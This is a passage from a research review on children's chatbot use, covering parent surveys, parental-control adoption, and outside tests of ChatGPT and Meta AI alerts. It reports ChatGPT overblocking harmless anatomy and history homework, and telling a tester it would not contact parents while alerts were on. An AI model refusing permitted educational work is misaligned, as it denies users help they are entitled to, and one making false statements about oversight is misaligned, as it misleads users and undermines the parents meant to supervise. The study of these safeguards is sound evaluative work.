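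Testing people with an adviser that is wrong half the time is harsh, because they wouldn't keep using such a chatbot. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used questions that the AI got right 75% of the time. The accuracy of 192 untrained participants rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to it. They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer it gave, but would have caught none of its mistakes. Showing them arguments for both answers didn't significantly improve accuracy overall, but it helped when the AI was wrong.

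In a second experiment, participants checked an AI's answers by searching online. They became more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones, which is worrying because a careful parent might check answers the same way.

A second AI can also write a critique that points out possible flaws. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites earlier work in which critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that critics can also invent problems, which would give a parent reading a child's chat another false alarm.

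All these experiments with a second AI measure whether people can judge correctness. The COVID-19 claims most resemble something a parent faces, since parents have to decide whether to believe health advice. Recchia and colleagues' questions about contract law and the grammar of an invented language are much less like what parents face.

None of these experiments tested whether a second AI helps an adult notice that a child is in trouble. Two AIs could argue over whether a child's "what's the point" meant boredom or despair, but the chat might not contain enough information to settle it, and the parent might have to ask the child.

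## Surveys of what parents know and which controls they use

In surveys, many parents don't know that their child chats with an AI, and few use the tools that companies offer for supervising a child's account.

### How many children use chatbots

In March 2026, 67% of American children aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot, according to a survey of 1,204 children by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families (*AI Use by Tweens and Teens*, 2026). The share was 58% among 9–12-year-olds and 77% among 16–17-year-olds.

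*Children's Online Experiences* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, found that 56% of British 8–17-year-olds had used AI of any kind, compared with 86% in Common Sense Media's American survey, but the two surveys asked about AI use differently. Common Sense Media gave children a list of examples that included AI summaries in search results, which 75% had come across. Ofcom asked about using AI for particular activities, so a child who had only read such a summary may have answered no.

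Survey results differ much more on personal conversations. *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU* (Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues, 2026) found that 5% of teenagers in four countries used AI for companionship. In four other European countries, nearly half of young people had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (Insurance Journal, 2026). In the United States, the Pew Research Center survey *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 12% of teenagers used AI for emotional support. The table adds figures from Common Sense Media and Ofcom.

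| Country and ages | What they used AI for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Netherlands, Poland and Spain, 12–17 | Companionship | 5% |
| UK, 8–17 | Someone to talk to, or a friend | about 6% (11% of AI users) |
| US, 13–17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Denmark, Netherlands, Poland and Spain, 12–17 | Personal advice | 18% |
| US, 9–17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | about 32% (37% of AI users) |
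| France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, 11–25 | Discussing intimate or personal matters | nearly half |

Much of this variation probably comes from the wording of the survey questions. A girl who asks ChatGPT how to make up with a friend has discussed a personal matter and perhaps received advice, but she probably wouldn't call it companionship. The highest figure also includes adults up to age 25. None of these numbers can be taken on its own as the share of children who confide in AI.

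### What parents believe

In autumn 2025, McClain and colleagues surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 and one parent of each. Among the teenagers, 64% said they used chatbots. Among the parents, 51% said their teenager did, 28% weren't sure, 18% said no and 4% had never heard of chatbots.

The difference of 13 percentage points is between two totals, so it gives only the minimum share of parents who didn't know their teenager used chatbots. If every parent who said yes was right, these parents made up 13% of the parent-teenager pairs, which is a fifth of the pairs in which the teenager used chatbots. But some parents may have said yes when their teenager said no, and each of them offsets, in the totals, a parent who missed real use. The same totals would fit a share as high as 49% of all pairs, or about three quarters of those in which the teenager used chatbots.

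In a 2024 Common Sense Media survey, only 37% of parents whose teenagers used generative AI knew about it, according to NewsNation's *Most teens use AI with little oversight*. The news site SAN adds that 23% of parents believed their child had never used it. Parents may be more aware of their teenagers' use now because chatbots are so familiar, but the 2024 survey and Pew's can't confirm a trend because the 2024 survey covered more kinds of AI.

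Before chatbots were common, parents also underestimated the risks their children encountered online. The California State Assembly cites a 2023 Microsoft survey in which 74% of teenagers said they had experienced an online risk in the past year, while 62% of parents thought their child had.

More parents in the Pew survey were unsure than said no, which is somewhat reassuring because unsure parents have more reason to ask than parents who are wrongly certain.

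Knowing that a child uses a chatbot is also much easier than knowing what the child uses it for. In Pew's survey, 79% of parents were fine with their teenager using a chatbot to search for information, and 58% were fine with it helping with schoolwork. Only 18% were fine with it giving emotional support or advice, and 58% were against this. Teenagers who confide in a chatbot may therefore have a good reason not to tell their parents.

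Teenagers also often don't tell adults about bad experiences. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 17% of children who used chatbots said one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. The last time it happened, 33% of these children told a trusted adult, 53% didn't, and the rest preferred not to say. So about 9% of all young chatbot users had seen something inappropriate and told no adult about the latest case. British children seem even less likely to tell an adult about harmful content on social media, games and other services. Ofcom found that 15% did so, up from 10% earlier in 2025.

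In Europe, by contrast, parents overestimated teenagers' use of AI for companionship. Della Volpe and colleagues found that 20% of parents thought teenagers mainly used AI for this, four times the share of teenagers who said they did. Parents also overestimated its use for personal advice (33%, against 18% of teenagers) and underestimated its use for searching for information (39%, against 56%).

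These results contradict the American ones less than they seem to. Della Volpe and colleagues surveyed separate samples of 557 parents and 539 teenagers, and asked the parents about young people in general. Parents who have read alarming news stories may believe that many teenagers have an AI friend without suspecting that their own child has one. Their beliefs about their own child matter more for supervision.

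Surveys like these are good evidence of what parents believe, since only parents can report it, but weaker evidence of what teenagers do. Pew recruited the teenagers through their parents, who had to give permission, and a teenager might not admit to something if a parent could see the answers. Of 2,067 eligible households, 1,458 completed both halves of the survey. Families in which parent and child barely speak were probably less likely to finish, so the real gap in knowledge may be wider than the survey found.

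### What parents and teenagers write on forums

Berkane and colleagues compared parents and teenagers using posts on Reddit forums, where teenagers write without a parent having signed them up. They collected every post from January 2023 to mid-July 2026 on six parenting forums and two teenagers' forums, more than 3.2 million in total. After removing deleted posts, duplicates and other unusable ones, they searched for the names of AI products and general words such as "chatbot", which left 10,780 posts.

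A language model then picked out the 1,628 posts that mentioned a companion app or described a young person using any AI for company, support, role play or something similar. Two people checked its choices on 200 posts. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.77 between the two people and 0.82 between the model and the answers they settled on after discussion.

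The researchers drew up 20 labels for types of use, risks, benefits and what parents did, starting from categories in earlier research and changing them as they read the posts. Two people labelled 100 posts by hand, and a language model labelled all 1,628. The model matched the human labels well on sexual content (0.85) but only moderately on emotional support as a benefit (0.57), so the figures for emotional support are less precise.

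Parents and teenagers raised dependence on AI about equally often, in 16% and 19% of posts. They differed most on sexual content, which parents raised far more often, and emotional support, which teenagers praised far more often. Parents named a companion app in 24% of posts, compared with 49% for teenagers. But parents mentioned one app, PolyBuzz, more often than teenagers did, typically after finding messages on a child's phone. This suggests that many parents learn about a companion app only once there is a problem.

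Teenagers also described concerns that the parents rarely or never mentioned in their posts. Many wrote about loneliness. Some objected to what a chatbot had told them about ideal bodies, and some had come across sexualised AI images of girls who looked underage. Others worried that an AI they used as a therapist had no duty of confidentiality.

In posts about AI companions, parents' responses depended on what they had noticed. A typical parent found an app, then blocked or deleted it. Parents described restrictions in 39% of posts, supervision in 37% and talking about rules or risks in 32%. Only 3% described joining in their child's use, and those posts were about young children.

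The samples have serious biases. There were few posts by parents, and parents tend to post when something has gone wrong. The parents and teenagers came from different families, and some parents were writing about much younger children. Teenagers who use Reddit also aren't typical of teenagers in general.

The language model kept any post that named a companion app, even if a teenager was only complaining that Character.AI was down. Such posts lower every percentage for teenagers, but they can't explain the reversal between teenagers and parents. Teenagers mentioned emotional support as a benefit about four times as often as they mentioned sexual content as a risk, while parents mentioned sexual content about nine times as often as emotional support.

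Still, the comparison measures what people write about, not what they know. A mother may know that her son complains about school to ChatGPT and see no reason to post about it on a forum. The study's explanation, that parents miss the conversations that leave no trace, fits the survey evidence that many don't know their children use chatbots at all. To test it properly, researchers would have to ask parents and children from the same families about the same conversations.

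### How many families talk about AI

In the Pew survey, 54% of parents said they had talked with their teenager about chatbots and 42% said they had not. Children gave similar answers in Common Sense Media's survey, where 56% said a parent had talked to them about using AI safely and 44% said none had. Even among children who used AI every day, 34% said none had.

The figure was much lower in *Parent-Child AI Discussions Are Uncommon*, a 2026 preprint by Liu, Wang and Yip. Berkane and colleagues report that it found only about a fifth of parents had talked with their child about appropriate AI use in the previous six months. The narrower question probably explains much of the difference. A parent who once warned a child that ChatGPT makes things up could answer yes to Pew but no to Liu and colleagues. If so, many families have talked about AI once but not recently, and both the chatbots and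 the child's use of them may have changed since.

Parents in poorer households are also less likely to talk with their teenagers about chatbots. McClain and colleagues found that 43% of parents with household incomes below $30,000 did so, compared with 56% of those with incomes of $75,000 or more. Yet 20% of teenagers in the poorest group did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 7% in the richest.

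Parents can find it harder to start a conversation when they don't know what their child is doing. In the UK government's *Media Literacy Parents Study Management Summary*, which covered online content in general, a quarter of parents of 8–14-year-olds said they found such conversations difficult because they weren't always aware of what their child was seeing.

### How many parents use the controls

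Few families used social media companies' supervision tools, according to old figures the companies have published. The California State Assembly cites news reports that fewer than 1% of minors on Discord and Snapchat had a parent using these tools in 2024, and that fewer than 10% of teenagers' Instagram accounts had supervision switched on at the end of 2022.

Parents report using device controls much more. In a 2025 survey by the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, 47% used screen-time controls on smartphones, 46% used controls on desktop computers and 35% on game consoles.

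The two sets of figures differ partly because the companies counted accounts while the institute asked parents. A father who set a time limit three years ago and has since given his daughter the passcode may still say he uses controls. But some of the difference is probably real, because one phone setting can cover every app, while a parent has to set up supervision separately on Discord, Snapchat and Instagram.

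None of these figures is about AI. A screen-time control can limit how long a child spends in a chatbot app, but only on one device. In Common Sense Media's survey, 78% of children who used AI did so on their own phone, computer or tablet, but 44% used it on a school device and 26% on a shared family one.

Children can also move from a controlled device to an uncontrolled one. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, 44% of teenagers who use AI have had an AI tool blocked or banned, and 59% of those, or about a quarter of all teenage AI users, switched to a personal device to get around the block. Because they switched to a personal device, many of the blocks were probably on school devices, where a parent's controls wouldn't apply.

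The most useful figure for ChatGPT would be the share of teenagers' accounts that are linked to a parent's. It was not public when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, its version for under-18s, in 2026. Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed the number of linked accounts among the things outsiders didn't know.

This makes it very hard to say how much good alerts to parents could do. Under the earlier illustrative assumptions about detection, reading and response, alerts would get help to about 99 of every 1,000 teenagers in crisis if 47% had linked accounts, which matches the share of parents who use screen-time controls on phones. If 10% had linked accounts, close to the old Instagram figure, 21 would get help, and if 1% did, as on Discord, 2 would. OpenAI could show which estimate is closest by publishing the share of its teenage users who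 have linked accounts.

### Why so few parents use them

Setting up controls takes time. The psychologist Jean Twenge, whom the California State Assembly quotes, described configuring the controls on a Mac as "a day-long exercise in frustration". Reviewers of child safety tools have also complained that most social media apps make their parental settings hard to find or use.

A parent may then have to repeat the work for many apps. The Assembly cites a study by the University of Michigan and Common Sense Media in which teenagers used an average of 40 apps. At ten minutes each, setting up controls on all of them would take nearly seven hours per child. Most of those apps probably don't need supervision, but the parent still has to find out which do. The controls on one app don't work with those on another, so a parent who supervises a child on Discord sees nothing when the conversation moves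 to Instagram.

Even parents who have set up every control may have more to do later, because the controls change. OpenAI, for example, introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in 2025 and expanded them in 2026, adding alerts about disordered eating to the existing ones about self-harm. Such changes may be improvements, but parents have to learn about them.

Many parents also know too little about the technology to look for its controls. In Della Volpe and colleagues' survey, 75% of parents knew little or nothing about the safety features in AI products that teenagers might use. Parents also have less experience with AI than their children. Common Sense Media (2026) found that more than two thirds of American 12–17-year-olds used AI regularly, compared with under half of parents. Many parents don't know much older and simpler rules either. In the UK, 83% of parents knew that social media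 platforms had minimum ages, but Ofcom found that only 32% could identify 13 as the usual one.

Some parents have less time and skill for supervising AI use than others, and a parent who works evenings and has never used a chatbot is short of both. The California State Assembly cites research on "digital parenting divides", which found that parents with more money, education and social connections are better placed to use the most effective strategies. Tools that parents must find and set up themselves may therefore do least for the children whose parents have the least time to supervise.

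There is less evidence about why parents don't use controls than about how many do. Twenge's complaint is one person's experience, and a survey showing that parents know little about safety features doesn't show that they would use them if they knew more. Torney and Radesky argue, mainly from experience with social media, that parental controls don't help most families because too few understand and use them. Some parents may also doubt that the controls work, or think that watching a sixteen-year-old's account would do more harm than good.

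The adoption figures also don't separate parents who gave up on controls from those who never wanted them. A mother who keeps the family computer in the kitchen and asks her son about ChatGPT over dinner may be supervising him well, but she would count as a non-user of controls.

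## How chatbot parental controls work and what tests found

Parents who use a chatbot's controls still depend on the company to notice danger and tell them in time. OpenAI has publicly described much of how ChatGPT's alert system works, and two outside groups have tested whether the alerts arrive.

### Linking an account to a teenager's

Some of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers don't require a parent. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users automatically get a version with extra safeguards if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the company's software estimates that they are under 18. But only a parent with a linked account can receive alerts, and teenagers without a linked parent have to set any quiet hours themselves.

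Either the parent or the teenager can send an invitation to link accounts by text message or email, and the other has to accept it. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent can link to several teenagers, but each teenager can link to only one adult at a time. This makes it clear who should respond to an alert, but if the parents live apart, only one of them gets alerts, even when the child is staying with the other.

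The parent can then change the settings below. The teenager can see them but can't change them while the accounts are linked.

| Setting | What it does | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Safety notifications | Alerts the parent to some serious dangers | On |
| Reduce sensitive content | Limits graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent role play | On |
| Saved memories | Lets ChatGPT draw on what it has stored about the teenager | On in most places |
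| Voice and image generation | Lets the teenager talk to ChatGPT and make pictures | On |
| Health | Lets the teenager connect health data | On where available |
| Model improvement | Lets OpenAI use the teenager's chats to improve its models | On |
| Study mode | Starts new chats in a tutoring mode that gives hints and asks questions | Off |
| Study hours | Does the same, but only at set times | Off |
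| Quiet hours | Blocks ChatGPT at set times | Off |

A parent who links the accounts and changes no settings gets alerts and a content filter, but no limit on when the teenager can use ChatGPT. OpenAI can also use the teenager's chats to improve its models unless someone switches that off.

Some settings do less than a parent might assume. For example, turning off Health disconnects a teenager's health data, but the teenager can still ask ChatGPT about a rash or a diet. Study hours change how new chats start but don't block anything.

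### From a flagged message to a parent's phone

When OpenAI introduced alerts in September 2025, they covered only self-harm. OpenAI's *Einführung von Kindersicherungen* (2025), the launch announcement, describes the process:

1. Automated systems look for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm.
2. If they find any, a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation.
3. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the linked parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out.

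OpenAI acknowledged that this would sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger, and argued that this was better than staying silent.

OpenAI added two kinds of alert in 2026. Since July, it has told linked parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violent threats or acts, according to its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). These alerts aren't meant to cover violent fiction, games, discussion of the news or general anger. They come later than the other alerts, after OpenAI has already deactivated the account.

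In August, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens and announced alerts about disordered eating. Trained reviewers check these alerts before they go out, as they do with self-harm alerts. The alerts cover only ordinary chats, not Work or Codex, two other parts of ChatGPT.

Most of the other changes that summer concerned schoolwork and time. In July, OpenAI let parents make Study mode the default and made reminders to take a break more frequent. In August, it added study hours and reminders that steer teenagers towards Study mode when they seem to want ChatGPT to do their homework.

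An alert to a parent briefly describes the type of concern and may list places to get help. It includes none of the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff won't provide a transcript if a parent asks. Lauren Haber Jonas, the company's head of youth well-being, told Wired that parents should get enough information to act while teenagers keep "some amount of teen privacy", according to CBU Banner (2025), a student newspaper.

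A mother who gets such an alert can't check for herself whether her son was planning to hurt himself or quoting a song, so she has to ask him. OpenAI advises parents to check in, ask about immediate safety, listen without judgement and help the teenager reach a professional or a helpline. Withholding the details protects the teenager's privacy, but it makes a lot depend on one conversation, which the parent may have to start without knowing what prompted the alert.

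### What Meta and Google offer

Meta gives parents regular information as well as alerts. Parents who supervise a teenager's account on Instagram, Facebook or Messenger can see which topics the teenager has asked Meta AI about in the past seven days, according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026). They can tap a broad topic, such as health and wellbeing, to see categories within it, such as fitness or mental health.

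In October 2026 Meta brought these tools to its separate Meta AI app. Parents there also see topics but not conversations, according to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026). CoRRiENTE's *Meta AIの10代向け保護者機能、日本でも開始。質問トピックやコンテンツを管理可能に* (2026) reports that the launch was worldwide.

A parent could learn from a list of topics that a child who never mentions mental health at home has been asking a chatbot about it. But the parent wouldn't know whether the child was writing a biology essay on depression or was too depressed to get out of bed. Meta links the list to conversation starters for parents that it developed with the Cyberbullying Research Center.

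Meta's alerts about suicide and self-harm began in July 2026. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) describes a process much like OpenAI's, in which an AI system flags chats and a person reviews each flagged chat before an alert goes out. Meta started with Instagram supervision in four English-speaking countries and planned to cover the rest of the world by the end of the year. In late October it extended alerts about repeated searches for self-harm content to Facebook, as Bell reported in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (2026).

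| | ChatGPT | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regular information for parents | None | Topics from the past seven days |
| Subjects of alerts | Self-harm, disordered eating, accounts closed over violence | Suicide and self-harm |
| When reviewers alert a parent | The concern is serious | The teenager may be at risk, even if the intent is ambiguous |
| Access to full chats | No | No |

As described, Meta's alert threshold is lower than OpenAI's, so it should catch more real crises but also raise more false alarms. Neither company's announcements include figures that would let a parent check this.

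Companies also differ on whether parents can switch the chatbot off. Google's Family Link lets parents turn off Gemini, as Driscoll and colleagues described. Meta's plans, announced in October 2025, would let parents turn off its AI characters but not its main assistant (Fortune, 2025). Meta paused teenagers' access to the characters in January 2026 (The American Bazaar, 2026). Parents can choose a stricter content setting for the assistant that makes it decline a wider range of requests.

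### New accounts that produced no alerts

The largest outside test of ChatGPT's controls is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by its Youth AI Safety Institute. Testers posing as teenagers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before ChatGPT for Teens launched (13 July to 17 August 2026) and the rest from 25 August to 28 September.

To find out what triggers an alert, the testers opened more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account before chatting. They posed as four invented teenagers aged 13 to 17, of whom one was suicidal, one self-harmed and two had eating disorders. Each conversation ran for a fixed time, from under five minutes to an hour, and the testers were explicit about the danger from the first few exchanges.

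None of these accounts produced an alert. In one chat on a linked account with alerts switched on, ChatGPT told the tester that it wouldn't contact the parents. A real teenager who believed this might feel betrayed if an alert went out.

After seeing a draft of the assessment, OpenAI replied that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent. It later added the delay to its help page as "up to a few hours". According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), a company representative said OpenAI uses this time to check the parent's identity so that it doesn't connect a teenager to the wrong adult. The representative said that linking is often much faster, and that OpenAI has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once linking is complete.

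Common Sense Media checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for more, but it stood by its interpretation. It didn't say how many accounts were in each group, or whether the three hours had passed before the conversations began. If a tester started chatting five minutes after linking an account, the alerts may not have been working yet, so that conversation might not be a fair test of them.

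How much the result proves depends on the missing numbers. If twelve accounts gave a fair test and ChatGPT sent alerts for 22% of such conversations, there would be about a 5% chance of getting no alerts, so the true share is probably below 22%. With only six fair tests, that limit rises to about 39%. The real uncertainty is larger because the testers used the same four characters repeatedly. Alerts about eating disorders also didn't go live until 10 September, so any earlier conversations involving the two characters with eating disorders couldn't have triggered one.

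Even the more generous limit would mean that most explicit conversations about suicide or eating disorders brought no alert. If the linking delay explains every failure, OpenAI still hadn't told parents about it, so a worried parent might link an account and assume the alerts were already on.

### Four alerts in several weeks of testing

Alerts did arrive on two accounts that the testers used for much longer. Both belonged to invented 13-year-olds and were linked to parent accounts. The testers sent prompts about many mental health conditions from each account. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance which prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline.

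| | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that warranted a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts to the parent | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days | Both within the hour |

One of the later alerts was about suicide and self-harm, and the other about disordered eating. Neither gave the time of the conversation that triggered it. The testers kept discussing both topics, but the parent's account received no further alerts.

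A single crisis can involve many prompts, so two alerts for 251 prompts doesn't mean that ChatGPT detects under 1% of crises. Tech Times UK's headline could leave readers with a similar impression. A suicidal teenager might send forty messages in an evening, and one alert would be enough to tell the parent. More alerts would add little, and some parents would probably mute them.

Many of the 251 prompts also concerned conditions for which OpenAI has never promised alerts, such as psychosis and mania. The later account raised two kinds of danger that alerts were supposed to cover, and the parent received alerts about both. The same data therefore give an alert rate of under 1% if counted by prompt, or 100% if counted by the kinds of danger that alerts were supposed to cover.

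To measure sensitivity, testers would need to test many accounts, each with one crisis, and count how many led to an alert. They would also need accounts with no crisis to measure false alarms, which can easily outnumber real ones when crises are rare. The assessment didn't measure false alarms, so it can't show what share of ChatGPT's alerts point to a real danger.

A parent who learns of a suicidal conversation after three days may be too late to help. The two later alerts arrived much faster, which is encouraging, but two alerts are too few to show that OpenAI usually meets its one-hour target.

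Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on how much sensitive material an account has built up, rather than on how serious any one message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and then mentions suicide for the first time may get no more protection than someone with a new account.

The tests can't establish whether this serious flaw exists. The accounts that produced alerts had been linked for longer than the new ones and had received far more crisis prompts. If each crisis message had a small chance of triggering an alert regardless of what came before, accounts with hundreds of these messages would also produce more alerts. The testers could separate these explanations by taking accounts linked for weeks and used only for homework, then starting a crisis conversation on half of them.

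### What ChatGPT's replies offered a teenager in crisis

If no alert goes out, the chatbot's reply may be the only thing that points a teenager towards help. The testers compared how ChatGPT replied to the same 201 prompts before and after the launch. The psychiatrists thought all of these prompts warranted a crisis resource.

| Share of replies that included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
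| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The drop from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts, which could easily be chance. The drop in hotlines was larger and varied by subject. The share of replies with a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression, from 64% to 32% for psychosis, and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm. For substance use, it rose from 4% to 58%.

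Before the launch, nearly every ChatGPT reply to these prompts contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was safe or feeling faint, but only 13% did afterwards. Replies also became about half as long but harder to read, with the average reading level rising from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade.

The clinicians reviewing the replies still thought much of the advice was sound, and some of it better than before. For example, ChatGPT refused to help hide an eating disorder from a parent and recognised physical symptoms that needed a doctor. It was less reliable at judging when to refer someone. It suggested a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which the clinicians thought warranted one.

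Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to stop marketing it to teenagers until it is safe. The missed referrals were a main reason. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets a minimum of 95% for detecting clear crisis disclosures, because missing one could be fatal. ChatGPT fell below that minimum for suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and psychosis and mania.

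How far short it fell depends on what counts as help. The 74% figure excludes replies that only encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult, and 94% of replies included that encouragement. For many teenagers, a parent or school nurse who comes at once may be more useful than a phone number. But one of the testers' invented teenagers lived with an abusive father. Alerting the parent could make things worse for a child like that, and a hotline might be the safest place to start.

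### Teenagers with adult accounts

None of these protections apply if ChatGPT treats the teenager as an adult. OpenAI uses software to estimate a user's age from signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they use ChatGPT. To check how well this works, the testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and behaved like much younger users. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, covering subjects such as middle-school homework and summer camp.

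ChatGPT never moved these accounts to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13. Its replies sometimes mentioned that age, so a parent who read them could reasonably assume that the teen safeguards were on.

Seven days may be too short for the software to identify a teenager, because it relies partly on the age of the account and patterns of use. The test also can't measure how often the software identifies real teenagers, whose habits over several months may reveal their age. But a user who says they are 13 has given the most direct evidence possible, and OpenAI promised in its announcement to act on a stated age.

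The testers also found that teenagers can get round some of the limits parents set, including quiet hours. In tests with Study mode off, the new homework reminders appeared 91% of the time, but ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of them. The testers saw only two reminders to take a break in nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch.

### How far to trust the assessment

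The assessment lists several limitations. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the launch of ChatGPT for Teens might not have caused the differences in the replies. All the testing took place in the San Francisco Bay Area and excluded voice conversations, image generation and group chats. The team also didn't calculate how often its raters agreed, which matters for judgements such as whether a reply referred someone to a professional.

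OpenAI disputes the findings more broadly, arguing that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched, according to Tech Times UK. This is true of the first half of the testing, which the testers deliberately ran early for comparison. It is also partly true of the second half, because the alerts about eating disorders went live more than three weeks after OpenAI announced them. But parents who read the announcement in August had no way to know that the alerts were not yet live.

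The Youth AI Safety Institute receives funding from the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic (which makes the rival chatbot Claude), Pinterest, and philanthropies such as the Walton Family Foundation. It discloses that some funders make products it tests, and says it has complete editorial independence. Its parent organisation, Common Sense Media (2026), announced in January that it and OpenAI were jointly backing a California ballot measure on children's AI safety.

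Money from OpenAI's foundation might make Common Sense Media more lenient towards OpenAI, though the harsh rating suggests that it didn't. Money from Anthropic might make it harsher towards a competitor, and it has rated Anthropic's Claude only a "moderate risk", according to Tech Policy Press. There is no evidence that funding influenced either rating. The most relevant parts of the assessment are also fairly easy to check, because anyone with two accounts and a few hours can see whether an alert arrives.

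### Subjects that trigger no alert

An earlier study tested a wider range of dangers. Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, used a simulated child's account linked to a parent's email address. Their test conversations covered seven areas: physical harm, pornography, invasion of privacy, health advice, fraud, hate speech and malware. They measured four things:

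- The notification rate was the share of sessions that led to an alert to the parent.
- Leak-through was the share of sessions in which ChatGPT gave an inappropriate answer.
- Overblocking was the share of harmless or educational requests that ChatGPT refused or heavily restricted.
- The intervention rate was the share of sessions in which the child saw a warning or a safer version of an answer.

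An AI model labeled each answer appropriate or inappropriate, and people checked all those labeled inappropriate and a tenth of the others.

Conversations about physical harm, pornography and health sometimes produced alerts, with physical harm producing the most. Conversations about privacy, fraud, hate speech and malware produced none. In two examples in the paper, the alerts arrived after four and twelve minutes, much sooner than the first alerts in Common Sense Media's tests. This suggests that alerts don't always require a long history of crisis messages.

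Ersoz and colleagues don't report how many sessions they ran, which makes their findings of zero alerts hard to interpret. Zero alerts in five hundred conversations about fraud would mean the system almost certainly ignores the subject, but zero in five would mean little. They used prompts written by an AI and didn't check them against real children's messages or with specialists in child development. They ran their tests before the changes of July and August 2026.

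The lack of alerts on these four subjects probably reflects OpenAI's design more than a malfunction, because the company had promised alerts only about self-harm at that point. Ersoz and colleagues want OpenAI to cover these subjects or let parents choose. Many of the parents in Yu and colleagues' study would probably agree, while most of the experts in that study preferred to keep alerts for crises. But a parent might well want to know that a scammer had persuaded their child to ask ChatGPT how to send money abroad.

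In these tests, ChatGPT gave almost no unsuitable answers in most areas, but it gave a few about health and sex. Older models did worse on the same kinds of prompts, so the content safeguards had improved, although the alerts still missed whole subjects.

Overblocking was the more common problem. ChatGPT refused harmless requests for help with anatomy homework, with historical texts that quoted slurs, and with avoiding hackers. Words associated with a forbidden subject seemed to trigger the refusals, even when the purpose was plainly educational. Ersoz and colleagues counted these refusals as overblocking because they valued learning highly, but some parents of younger children might prefer the caution.

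Parents can't make that choice if they don't know about the refusals. ChatGPT's alerts cover only danger, so a father isn't told when it refuses to help his daughter with her biology homework, and he has no reason to wonder whether the content filter is too strict. Meta's list of topics includes questions that Meta AI declined to answer, so it would at least show him that she had asked about health. But he would have to ask her whether she got an answer.

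## Trials and reviews of parental controls and parent training

A parental control can work as the company describes and still have no effect on the child. To find out whether supervision helps, researchers have to compare supervised children with similar children whose parents do less or do something else. Almost all of this research concerns the internet, phones and social media. The trials have measured screen time, data use and parents' confidence, but not what children do with AI, so their results apply to chatbots only where the same causes operate.

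### Forty studies of control software

*Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?* (Livingstone, Stoilova and Bulger, 2023) reviews 40 articles on filters, time limits, monitoring apps and similar tools. The reviewers selected them from 1,656 articles they found by searching five databases in March 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Thirty of the 40 reported what happened in families that used the controls, and some reported more than one kind of result.

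| Result | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 17 | Children saw less sexual content |
| No change | 12 | Children easily got round the controls |
| Lost opportunities | 6 | Children had less freedom to socialise online |
| Harm | 8 | Families argued more |

Seventeen of the 30 studies found benefits, but that count doesn't settle whether the software works. Twenty of the studies were surveys, which can't easily separate the effect of the software from the effect of the parents who choose it. For example, a mother who installs a filter may also ask her child more questions, and either could have protected the child.

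The benefits were also small. In one European survey, filters accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation in children's exposure to sexual content, and in the UK they made no difference. An Australian study found a much larger drop in the pornography that pupils saw after a control app was introduced, but the school had also taught media literacy and made its punishments stricter.

The evidence of harm also doesn't establish cause. A Latvian study followed families for a year and found that children whose parents used controls were more likely to develop compulsive internet use. The researchers attributed this to overly strict parenting, but parents may also have installed the controls because they already saw a problem coming.

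Livingstone and Stoilova concluded that the evidence doesn't support relying on controls alone, but that controls can help as part of a wider approach that includes talking and agreeing on rules. They were cautious about the second conclusion because no study had matched parents' reasons for using a control with what it achieved. For example, a study of pornography is of little use to a father who installs a filter because he fears cyberbullying.

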